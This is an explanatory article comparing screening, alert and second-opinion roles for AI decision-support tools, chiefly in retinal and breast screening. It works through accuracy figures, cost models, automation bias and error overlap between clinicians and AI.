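# Choosing the role of an AI decision-support tool: screening tool, alert system or second opinion

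## The three roles and how they differ

An AI decision-support tool is software that assesses a case and passes its assessment to the people responsible for the decision. Hospitals use such tools to read scans, banks to spot fraud and employers to sort job applications. The tool's place in the work matters as well as its accuracy, because it determines which cases people examine and what they already have in mind when they do. Three roles are common. A screening tool assesses every case first and determines which ones people examine, or how closely. An alert system runs in the background and interrupts a person, or reorders the queue, when a case looks urgent. A second-opinion tool gives its assessment after a person has recorded a decision, which the person may then revise.

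### One photograph, three routes

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye (diabetic retinopathy). The early stages cause no symptoms, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes every year or two. In England, up to three trained people grade the photographs and send patients with "referable" disease, the kind that needs a specialist, to a hospital eye clinic. Suppose a model scores one patient's photograph just below its threshold for flagging, but the model is wrong and the patient should go to the clinic.

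If the model works as a screening tool, no grader opens the photograph. The patient is invited to the next round, and the damage has a year or more to get worse. Many American clinics already use a retinal system called IDx-DR this way. *Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) reports that patients with a negative result do not go on to an eye specialist. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, IDx-DR found 87.2% of true cases in the 900-patient trial behind its 2018 approval, so it missed roughly one in eight.

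If the model works as an alert system, the photograph keeps its place in the graders' queue because no flag moves it to the top. A grader will probably still find the damage, but later than if the model had flagged it. If the model gives a second opinion, a grader has already looked at the photograph and recorded "refer" when the software's negative result appears. The grader then has to decide whether to stand by the referral or withdraw it.

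The photograph, the model and the score are the same in all three roles, but the same model error has different consequences. With a screening tool the patient misses a referral, with an alert system the patient waits longer, and with a second opinion the outcome depends on whether the grader stands by their own reading. The roles also differ when the model is right and the grader is careless. A second opinion gives the grader a chance to correct an oversight, while an alert only brings the photograph to the same careless grader sooner.

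Three questions distinguish the roles. The table below gives the answers for each role and for concurrent advice, which is AI output that a person sees while still deciding. Concurrent advice is the usual comparison for the other arrangements.

| Role | When does the output reach the person? | Which cases does no person see? | Who acts if the AI raises nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening tool | Before any human judgement | Those the AI clears, if clearing ends the matter | Nobody, until the next screening |
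| Alert system | While the case waits, or during other work | None, if people still handle every case in turn | The person responsible, in the ordinary course |
| Second opinion | After a recorded decision | None | Nobody needs to; the first decision stands |
| Concurrent advice | During the judgement | None | The person deciding, who may take silence for an all-clear |

Published work uses other names for these roles, and some names have conflicting meanings. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023) uses "concurrent reader" and "second reader", which match the terms here, and "triage" for moving urgent scans up the list. In research on retinal screening, "triage" means removing low-risk images from the human queue altogether. "AI first" is more confusing still, because Dai and Singh use it for the gatekeeper arrangement, in which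 the AI decides who reaches the specialist, while *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) uses it for concurrent advice, in which the physician receives the case and the prediction together. It is safest to classify a tool by what happens to the cases it does not flag.

That test also works outside medicine. Software that ranks job applications is a screening tool if recruiters open only the top of the list. A fraud warning that interrupts a bank clerk about to release a payment is an alert, because the clerk was already handling the payment. The same model is a screening tool if staff review only the payments it flags. Software that comments on a programmer's finished code gives a second opinion.

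### Measuring accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a person or system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. To judge how far to trust a flag, one instead needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. This value depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all incoming cases that have the condition.

In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) ran eight commercial systems on 201,438 visits to a London screening programme and compared the results with the final human grade. About 12.5% of visits with gradable photographs involved referable disease. The figures below show the results for two of the systems, MONA and NEC, scaled to 1,000 gradable visits.

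| Per 1,000 visits | MONA | NEC |
|---|---|---|
| Referable disease, flagged | 105 | 123 |
| Referable disease, missed | 20 | 2 |
| No referable disease, flagged | 118 | 608 |
| No referable disease, cleared | 757 | 267 |
| All flagged cases | 223 | 731 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 99% |
| Specificity | 87% | 31% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 17% |

NEC misses almost nothing, but it flags nearly three quarters of all visits. MONA would save the graders far more work but would miss 20 patients. A single system has the same trade-off when its owner moves the threshold, the score above which it flags a case. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. MONA and NEC are different products, so the table shows the direction of the trade-off but not its exact size for any one system. Six of the eight systems came with a second threshold meant for more severe disease. It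 produced fewer false alarms and found less referable disease overall, though some systems still caught most of the severe cases.

So it helps to know which kinds of cases a system misses. MONA flagged 98.4% of cases of moderate-to-severe retinopathy and 96.8% of cases of the most advanced form. About 97% of its misses, calculated from the London figures, were patients with mild retinopathy plus damage at the macula, the centre of the retina. These patients still needed referral, but most were in less immediate danger than one might assume from the number alone.

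The scores a tool needs also depend on its role. The English programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, partly to spare hospitals needless referrals. NEC falls far short on specificity, but if it were used as a first filter, its false alarms would go to a grader rather than a hospital and would take only minutes to read. MONA just misses the sensitivity standard. In a screening role, this shortfall is more worrying than NEC's, because no grader would review the cases MONA missed.

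The effect of the base rate follows from a short formula:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When the condition is rare, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the Italian version of Retmarker, another of the eight London systems, on 1,051 patients at a hospital in Lodi. The system wrongly flagged 24.0% of patients without referable disease, close to the 24.6% in London. But 33% of its flags in London were true cases, compared with only 9.2% in Lodi, mainly because just 2.4% of the Lodi patients had referable disease, since the clinic had left out anyone with a known diagnosis. The comparison is a little rough because the Lodi definition of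 "referable" did not cover disease of the macula, and the software versions may differ. Still, a hospital that bought the system expecting the London 33% could find that a much smaller share of its flags are true cases.

### Anchoring and automation bias

All these figures describe the software alone. Once a person sees its output, two habits of mind come into play.

Anchoring is the influence of the first judgement a person sees or makes on their later judgements. Researchers often measure it as the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 20, hears 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone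 and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Moving towards advice is often sensible, because averaging two independent estimates can be, but it becomes a problem when people move as far towards bad advice as towards good. The anchor can be the machine's answer when advice is concurrent, whereas it is the person's own answer when the AI gives a second opinion. Dai and Singh base their mathematical comparison of the gatekeeper and second-opinion roles on that difference.

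Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it flags nothing. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. In about 7% of the AI-aided judgements in the pathology experiment, experts who had been right alone went wrong along with the AI. Some of those reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, given the two-week gap, and the experts' accuracy improved overall with the AI. The effects are larger when researchers plant the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of a supposed AI. When its suggestion was wrong, even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had first shown the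 readers ten correct suggestions in a row to build trust, so the drop in daily practice could well be smaller. AI also misleads people when it fails to flag something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, in which AI output that missed a cancer cut the readers' median sensitivity by 32 percentage points. Eye tracking suggested that this was partly because the readers' gaze settled on fewer of the places it should have.

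### The characteristic error of each role

A screening tool's misses are hard to notice. In the MONA column, there are 20 patients with referable disease among 777 cleared ones. The graders see only the flagged cases, so they won't learn of these misses unless someone checks the cleared cases. In the London programme, a higher-level grader already re-reads 10% of the pictures in which the first human grader found no disease. Even a formal study can leave some cleared patients without a full check. Vassallo and colleagues found no missed referable case in Lodi, but 15 patients whom the AI had cleared never received a complete specialist report.

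An alert system wears out doctors' attention. In Lodi, ten of every eleven flags were for patients without referable disease. A clinic can tolerate that when each flag means one more picture for an ophthalmologist to read. If each flag interrupted a doctor during other work, the doctor would soon learn to dismiss them, including the true ones. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* attributes this alert fatigue to frequent alerts of low value.

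A second opinion can fail because people ignore it or because they adopt it too readily. Dai and Singh point to a trial with 50 physicians in which a chatbot did not significantly improve diagnosis, largely because the physicians dismissed advice that contradicted their own first diagnosis. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports over-adoption among trainee radiologists, who rated mammograms and then reconsidered their ratings after seeing AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, which is the purpose of a second opinion, but others did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI, so the output may have reassured them without prompting them to re-examine the image.

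### At once, after a first review, or on request

In their review *Artificial intelligence and computer-aided diagnosis in diagnostic decisions*, Brunyé, Mitroff and Elmore (2026) pose five questions for designers of diagnostic AI. They ask what information the system should present and in what format, when it should present it, how it should show its reasoning, how it affects bias and complacency, and what long reliance does to doctors' skills. Elmore, the senior author, works at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* lists three options for timing. The advice can appear at once, after an initial review, or whenever the physician switches it on. The first option is concurrent advice and the second is a second opinion. Advice on request can be either, depending on when the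 physician asks. The timing question does not cover screening tools and alerts, because it applies only when a physician is already looking at the case.

Brunyé and colleagues cautiously favour delayed or switchable advice. However, Gleeson and colleagues report that several studies of chest-scan software found concurrent reading faster than second reading, in which the advice is delayed, with only slightly poorer performance. Letting physicians decide whether to request advice does not remove automation bias either. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered the critical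 evaluation of AI output. About 70% consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with the planted errors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning.

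## Comparing the roles by risk, error rates and cost

The right role for an AI depends on local figures, such as how common the condition is, how often the expert and the AI make errors, and how much harm or expense each kind of error causes. With these figures, one can estimate the harm and expense of each role before installing anything.

| Input | How to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Base rate | Count the confirmed cases among all recent arrivals, including arrivals that nobody flagged. |
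| Cost of a miss and cost of a false alarm | Ask the people who live with the consequences how many unnecessary treatments they would accept to prevent one miss. Only the ratio affects the choice of role. |
| The expert's sensitivity and specificity | Have several experts judge cases whose true answer later tests have settled, alone and at their usual pace. |
| The AI's sensitivity and specificity | Run a silent trial, in which the AI assesses live local cases and nobody sees its output. |
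| Overlap of errors | Give the expert and the AI the same cases and count how often both are wrong. |
| Time until harm | Find out from past cases how fast an untreated case gets worse, and compare that with the present wait. |
| Cases per available expert | Divide the arrivals in a week by the number of cases the experts can handle in a week. |

The base rate and the expert's sensitivity are easy to get wrong. People often take the base rate from the vendor's trial, but the rate varies between sites, and it was five times as high in the London retinal programme as at the hospital in Lodi. An expert's sensitivity looks better than it is if the sample contains only cases that someone flagged at the time, because that leaves out the cases that were missed.

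A doctor can check the cost ratio by looking at the treatment threshold it implies. If a miss costs 150 and an unnecessary treatment costs 50, treatment is worthwhile for any patient whose risk is above 25%, because the two expected costs are equal at that risk (0.25 × 150 = 0.75 × 50). A doctor who finds 25% far too low a threshold has probably set the cost of a miss too high.

### Dai and Singh's model

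The model by Dai and Singh uses the base rate, the two costs and the four accuracy figures. It comes from a December 2024 working paper that seems not to have appeared in a journal. It compares three options, which are a specialist working alone, a screening tool ("AI first") and a second opinion ("AI second"), but does not cover alert systems.

The model's central assumption is about what happens when the second judgement contradicts the first. Each judgement has a "strength", which is the probability that the truth agrees with it and the other judge has made an error. If the second judgement is at least as strong as the first, the specialist always accepts it. If it is weaker, the specialist accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two strengths:

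Probability of accepting the second judgement = min{1, strength of the second ÷ strength of the first}

The rule comes from a statistical sampling algorithm that psychologists have used to model how people adjust an initial guess.

To write out the results, let p be the base rate. Let m be a judge's miss rate (1 − sensitivity) and f the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity), with a subscript A for the AI and S for the specialist. There are three kinds of conflict to consider:

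- With AI first, the AI flags the patient and the specialist disagrees. The specialist's own negative wins with probability k = min{1, (1 − p)f_A ÷ (p·m_S)}.
- With AI second, the specialist clears the patient and the AI then flags them. The AI's positive wins with probability u = min{1, p·m_S ÷ ((1 − p)f_A)}.
- With AI second, the specialist finds disease and the AI then disagrees. The AI's negative wins with probability v = min{1, (1 − p)f_S ÷ (p·m_A)}.

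The probabilities of the two errors, for a randomly chosen patient, are then as follows.

| Role | Missed diagnosis | Unnecessary treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | p·m_S | (1 − p)·f_S |
| AI first | p[m_A + (1 − m_A)·m_S·k] | (1 − p)·f_A·[f_S + (1 − f_S)(1 − k)] |
| AI second | p[m_S·m_A + (1 − m_S)·m_A·v + m_S(1 − m_A)(1 − u)] | (1 − p)[f_S·f_A + f_S(1 − f_A)(1 − v) + (1 − f_S)·f_A·u] |

When the AI assesses patients first, a patient with the disease goes undiagnosed if the AI clears them, or if the AI flags them and the specialist wrongly overrules it. The expected cost per patient is the sum of the probabilities of these two errors, each multiplied by the cost of that error.

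In this model, a screening tool can reduce misses only when the AI is more sensitive than the specialist and the base rate is high, because the AI's positive result then sways specialists who would otherwise have missed the disease. At a low base rate, even an AI that is less sensitive and less specific than the specialist can be worth using, because it clears some healthy patients whom the specialist would have treated.

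### A worked example

Dai and Singh give an example in which the AI has a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.62, so it misses few cases but raises many false alarms. The specialist has a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.95. A miss costs 150 and an unnecessary treatment costs 50. The table shows the results of the formulas at three base rates.

| Base rate | Role | Missed, per 1,000 patients | Treated unnecessarily, per 1,000 | Cost per patient |
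|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No AI | 23 | 45 | 5.70 |
| 0.10 | AI first | 25 | 17 | **4.65** |
| 0.10 | AI second | 24 | 39 | 5.52 |
| 0.33 | No AI | 76 | 34 | **13.06** |
| 0.33 | AI first | 84 | 13 | 13.16 |
| 0.33 | AI second | 62 | 85 | 13.48 |
| 0.50 | No AI | 115 | 25 | 18.50 |
| 0.50 | AI first | 127 | 10 | 19.46 |
| 0.50 | AI second | 59 | 119 | **14.79** |

At a base rate of 0.10, the screening tool has the lowest cost because it avoids many unnecessary treatments. At 0.50, the second opinion has the lowest cost because it halves the number of missed cases. Between these two rates, using no AI has the lowest cost.

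The order matters because of patients whom the AI flags and the specialist would clear. At a base rate of 0.50, if the AI goes first, the specialist's negative always prevails and the patient goes home. If the specialist goes first, the AI's positive prevails 61% of the time, even though the two assessments are the same in either order.

Dai and Singh put the limits of the no-AI band at 0.31 and 0.35. Both follow from short calculations. A screening tool adds cost when the AI clears patients with the disease whom the specialist would have caught, by an average of 150 × 0.03 × 0.77 = 3.465 per patient with the disease. It reduces cost when the AI clears healthy patients whom the specialist would have treated, by an average of 50 × 0.62 × 0.05 = 1.55 per healthy patient. At a base rate of p, the two balance when p × 3.465 = (1 − p) × 1.55, so p = 0.31. Between 0.31 and about 0.65, the screening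 tool costs more than no AI. Above 0.65 it again costs less than no AI, because the AI's positive results then sway some specialists who would have missed the disease, but the second opinion costs even less.

The figure of 0.35 comes from comparing the second opinion with the screening tool. At these base rates, the two roles differ only for patients whom the AI flags and the specialist clears, because the second opinion leads to treatment for some of them and the screening tool for none. Treating all of them would save 150 × 0.23 × 0.97 = 33.465 per patient with the disease and waste 50 × 0.95 × 0.38 = 18.05 per healthy patient. The break-even base rate is 18.05 ÷ (18.05 + 33.465) = 0.35.

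However, at 0.35 the second opinion becomes cheaper only than the screening tool. By the same cost formulas, it becomes cheaper than no AI at about 0.37. At 0.36, for instance, no AI costs 14.02 per patient, the second opinion 14.11 and the screening tool 14.28. No AI is therefore cheapest from 0.31 to about 0.37, a slightly wider range than the paper states. Leaving the AI out saves little within this range, at most 1.5% compared with the better of the two AI roles.

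### The glaucoma simulation

Dai and Singh also apply the model to glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They took a public dataset of 210 patients, 47 of whom had glaucoma, and fitted a statistical model that predicts each patient's risk from age, gender and simple eye measurements. Then they calculated the expected cost of each role, assuming specialists have a sensitivity of only 60% and a specificity of 95%. They varied the AI's accuracy, with sensitivity between 85% and 95% and specificity below the specialists'.

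When a miss cost three times as much as an unnecessary treatment, the second opinion cost 38% to 68% less than no AI and 23% to 46% less than the screening tool. When the two errors cost the same, the screening tool was best, costing 25% to 45% less than no AI and 23% to 45% less than the second opinion. When specialists were highly sensitive, using the AI for every patient could worsen results.

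These savings are large, but they come from a simulation in which no doctor or AI read any photographs. The accuracy figures come from a study of a different disease, diabetic retinopathy, and the low sensitivity assumed for specialists leaves many missed cases for the AI to correct. Dai and Singh also report that choosing the role for each patient according to predicted risk always did at least as well as the best single role. This was almost guaranteed, since the calculation picks the lowest-cost role for each patient and then scores the result with the same cost formula. The simulation does show how strongly the best choice of role depends on the cost ratio, which is the input people are least likely to have measured.

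### How much depends on the assumptions

Suppose the specialist were an ideal reasoner who knew all the error rates, combined both judgements correctly and treated every patient whose risk came out above 25%. The order of the judgements would then make no difference, because the evidence would be the same either way. Free advice could also never do harm, because the specialist could ignore it if it didn't help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a general class of decisions.

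In the worked example the ideal reasoner would follow a different policy in each range of base rates:

- Below 0.31, treat only when both judges find disease.
- Between 0.31 and 0.35, follow the specialist and ignore the AI.
- Above 0.35, treat when either judge finds disease.

An ideal reasoner's cost per patient would be 4.65, 13.06 and 10.79 at the three base rates in the table. In the middle range the AI neither helps nor harms the ideal reasoner, so leaving it out is not strictly better at any base rate. The finding that some patients are better off without AI therefore depends on how the model's specialist handles disagreement. So does the screening tool's advantage at low base rates, because an ideal reasoner who received a second opinion at a base rate of 0.10 would also reach 4.65.

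The obvious reason to use a screening tool is to save specialists' time, but Dai and Singh set the cost of a consultation at zero. In their example, the AI would send only 44% of patients to the specialist at a base rate of 0.10. Once a consultation costs about 0.7, or 1.4% of the cost of an unnecessary treatment, the no-AI band disappears and the screening tool takes its place. At a base rate of 0.50, the screening tool overtakes the second opinion only if a consultation costs more than 14.

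The model also counts a diagnosis made in three months the same as one made today. That is tolerable for glaucoma, but it makes the model useless for stroke, where waiting time can outweigh the other factors.

The model's rule for handling disagreement is doubtful. Anchoring should favour the first judgement, but under this rule the second always prevails when the two are equally strong, and sometimes even when it is weaker. Compared with an ideal reasoner who weighed only the probabilities, the model's specialist leans towards the later opinion. This fits poorly with the trial Dai and Singh cite in support, in which physicians tended to dismiss a chatbot that contradicted them.

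Acceptance also changes over time and varies between doctors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. Dai and Singh's rule has no term for a doctor's temperament or growing familiarity with the tool.

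We therefore replace the rule with a simple acceptance rate to test how much the result depends on it. In the worked example at a base rate of 0.50, the second opinion costs less than no AI as long as specialists accept at least one in eight of the AI's positives that contradict their own reading. Most specialists would probably accept that many. At a base rate of 0.33, the cost of the second opinion rises only from 13.16 to 14.22 as acceptance goes from never to always, so the rule makes little difference.

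### When the expert and the AI make the same mistakes

Dai and Singh assume that the AI's errors are independent of the specialist's, which would make the AI as likely to catch a case the specialist missed as any other case. This assumption is often false. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes a way to audit shared errors, the lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI.

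If a specialist and an AI each find 80% of true cases, the specialist misses 200 of every 1,000. The value of the AI's second opinion depends on how many of those 200 it catches, which depends on the correlation between the specialist's misses and the AI's. A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and 1 means that both miss exactly the same cases.

| Correlation of misses | Both miss, per 1,000 true cases | Missed by the specialist, caught by the AI |
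|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.50 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 40 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

The AI's sensitivity is 80% in every row, so a buyer who looked only at that number could not tell a second opinion that catches 160 patients the specialist missed from one that catches none. The problem is smaller for a very sensitive AI. In Dai and Singh's example, the AI misses only 30 of every 1,000 true cases, so even if the specialist also missed all 30, the AI would still catch 200 of the specialist's 230 misses.

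Overlap among false alarms can do even more damage when the condition is rare. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000, with a doctor and an AI who each find 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the errors are independent, the AI repeats a hundredth of the doctor's false alarms, and two flags raise the chance to 83.1%, which may well be enough to justify treatment. If the AI repeats a tenth of them, two flags mean only a 33% chance. If it repeats half, the chance is 9%, only slightly higher than after one flag.

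People who don't realise that they share evidence with an AI can do worse with its advice than without it. Amin and colleagues use the term correlation neglect for treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same information. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. In their model, a doctor with ten equally informative clues might consult an AI whose estimate averages four clues, three of which the doctor already knows. Using the AI's estimate and allowing for the overlap would reduce the doctor's expected squared error by about 3%, but treating the AI as an independent adviser would count the three shared clues twice and increase the error by about 2%.

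In this model, advice can do harm only if the human already has more than half of the AI's evidence and the AI is fairly weak. If the overlap is small, even a doctor who double-counts the shared evidence gains from the advice. Double-counting can therefore be a reason, separate from anchoring, to withhold AI advice, and it applies equally to concurrent advice and second opinions. The model also suggests that a second opinion is most promising where the AI has read something the doctor has not, such as years of old records, and not just the same X-ray. However, the model is theoretical and relies on simplified bell-curve assumptions, and the effect in the example is small.

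The two accuracy figures are not enough to work out the overlap. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes the more general point that even well-calibrated predictions do not show which party is better on which cases. Finding that out requires both parties' judgements on the same cases and the true outcomes. This audit is not complicated, but it requires cases with a settled answer, and a hospital would have to repeat it whenever the vendor updates the software. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that current reporting standards for clinical AI do not seem to require the overlap figure, so a buyer may have to ask for it or measure it.

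### Estimating the best arrangement from data

Another way to avoid the doubtful assumptions is to measure how people respond to the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) does this without needing a theory of anchoring or overconfidence. It estimates a single curve, V(x), the share of cases people judge correctly when the AI shows them a probability x of a "yes".

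The AI's scores must first be calibrated, so that the answer is "yes" in 70% of the cases scored 0.7. For a case scored x, an AI deciding alone would then be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The most accurate choice is to let the AI decide where the curve lies below that figure, because people with the AI's advice do worse there than the AI alone, and to have a person decide where the curve lies above it.

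The shape of the curve determines how much to tell that person. Suppose two equally common groups of cases have scores of 0.4 and 0.6. If people do better on average when they see these scores than when they see 0.5 for every case, the tool should show them. Otherwise it should show 0.5, since people may do worse with the separate scores, perhaps because a firm score makes them stop looking. Full disclosure is best where the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards.

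Agarwal and colleagues tried the method on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 members of the public judged 30 statements each while seeing the probability that GPT-4o, then a leading model, gave to each statement being true. When that score was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, so they knew or found out things that the score did not reflect. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated almost certainly true than on those it scored near 0.5, but the curve was still roughly bowl-shaped, so there was no reason to hide the scores.

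The researchers used the curve to predict how accurate several arrangements would be, then tested them on 2,000 new participants. The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% | 74.7% |
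| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its score | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were close, in a much harder test than Dai and Singh's model has faced. Dividing the work between people and the AI helped, but once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its scores on the rest added almost nothing. This partly agrees with Dai and Singh's advice to leave AI out of the uncertain middle, although they use "uncertain" to describe the patient's risk before any test, while Agarwal and colleagues use it to describe the AI's own score.

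The largest error in the table is for unaided people, who did better than the curve predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were easy for people too. This is another case of error overlap, though a mild one, with a correlation between the human and AI assessments of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

Once researchers have measured the curve, they can use it to predict the best arrangement for a better model without a new experiment on people. In a revision of August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web search and classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly on its own. The best arrangement still gave people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but its predicted accuracy was 86.7%, only slightly higher than the model's alone. If people decided every case after seeing the new model's scores, predicted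 accuracy would fall to 83.0%, lower than the model's alone. These predictions assume that people would treat the new model's scores as they treated GPT-4o's, and the radiologists' changing habits are a reason to doubt that.

The method has two drawbacks for a hospital. The experiment counted both kinds of error equally, so a hospital would have to build its own cost ratio into the curve, which the method allows. The method also leaves out second opinions, because the person always sees the AI's score before deciding. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that an ideal statistical rule combining people's answers with the AI's scores would reach 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for their best arrangement. A second opinion therefore has little room to improve on that arrangement when lay people check facts. Specialists who examine the patient themselves may have more to add, but a hospital can find out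 only by recording their judgements before they see the AI's.

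## Screening: letting the AI decide which cases people see

Breast screening offers the best evidence on what happens when an AI sorts cases, because researchers have tested AI in several roles on the same kind of image. In many European programmes, two radiologists separately read each woman's mammograms (X-rays of the breasts). If they disagree, a third reader or a small meeting arbitrates. The clinic then recalls the woman for more tests or invites her back at the next round, two or three years later. About six in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so nearly all the mammograms that radiologists read twice are from women without cancer.

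### Three ways to sort the cases

The AI first gives each examination a score for how suspicious it looks. What happens next depends on the variant.

| Variant | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores | Who can catch a cancer that the AI scored low? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the lowest | No human look | Usual reading | Usual reading | Nobody, until the next round or the first symptoms |
| Clear the lowest, recall the highest | No human look | One or two radiologists | Automatic recall | Nobody, until the next round or the first symptoms |
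| Skip nobody | One radiologist | One radiologist, who may see the AI's marks | Two radiologists, who see the AI's marks | The one radiologist |

Whoever sets the threshold for clearing low-scoring cases can start from safety or from workload. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews a simulation of each approach. Yala and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score the AI had given to any cancer that radiologists had caught in a set of American mammograms. On new cases, the AI cleared 19% of examinations and missed one of 173 cancers. Dahlblom and colleagues in Sweden instead chose a threshold that would clear about half of all examinations. This saved 49% of the readings but missed six of 127 cancers.

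Norwegian data show the trade-off in finer steps. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* lists the AI's scores, from 1 to 10, for 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and for 12,642 examinations of women without cancer. The table, calculated from those counts, shows how much reading a programme would avoid and how many of these cancers it would miss if it cleared every examination up to a given score.

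| Scores cleared | Healthy women cleared | Screen-detected cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.9% | 3 (0.3%) |
| 1 to 3 | 41.5% | 6 (0.6%) |
| 1 to 5 | 58.4% | 15 (1.6%) |
| 1 to 7 | 73.3% | 26 (2.7%) |
| 1 to 9 | 90.9% | 69 (7.3%) |

Raising the cutoff from 7 to 9 clears another 18% of the healthy women but more than doubles the missed cancers. A later study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms from the same programme had results close to those in the fourth row. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that the AI in that study could have cut human readings by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

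The Norwegian sample also included 305 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. The AI scored more than a third of them 7 or less. Clearing those women would not miss any more cancers than current practice does, because the radiologists had missed these cancers too.

Some designs go further and also recall women with the highest scores automatically. In a Danish simulation by Lauritzen and colleagues, also in the Sossavi review, the AI cleared women with scores under 5, recalled those with scores above 9.989 and left the rest to two radiologists. The researchers had set both thresholds on a separate set of cases. Readings fell by 63%, recalls by 19% and cancers found by 1.5%, from 791 to 779. Automatic recalls are less risky than automatic clearances because further tests will normally correct a mistaken recall, though only after some worry and perhaps a biopsy.

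In the most cautious variant, a radiologist still reads every examination, and the AI changes only the number of readers. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, examinations with AI scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists could also see the AI's marks on the image. These were the vendor's default thresholds. Radiologists were also expected to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations had a single reader. That works out at 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial measured.

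### The pooled results

Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million examinations and compared each use of AI with conventional reading, mostly by two radiologists. In the table, 1.00 means no change, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

| Use of the AI | Studies | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases (triage) | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
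| Independent reader in place of a radiologist | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Marks on the screen during reading | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |
| All | 13 | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 1.00 (0.88–1.15) |

Sorting looks best because it leads to 11% fewer recalls with as many cancers found. In the review, it cut first readings by 44% to 70%, although the cut was only 19% with Yala's cautious threshold. Radiologists may find more cancers with on-screen marks, a form of concurrent advice, but two studies are too few to be sure. They also still have to read every case.

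Nine of the 13 studies were simulations, in which researchers ran the AI on old images and worked out what would have happened. A simulation cannot show how radiologists behave once they know that an AI has removed the easy cases. It is also hard to tell whether the AI was right to flag women whom nobody recalled at the time, because they had no further tests.

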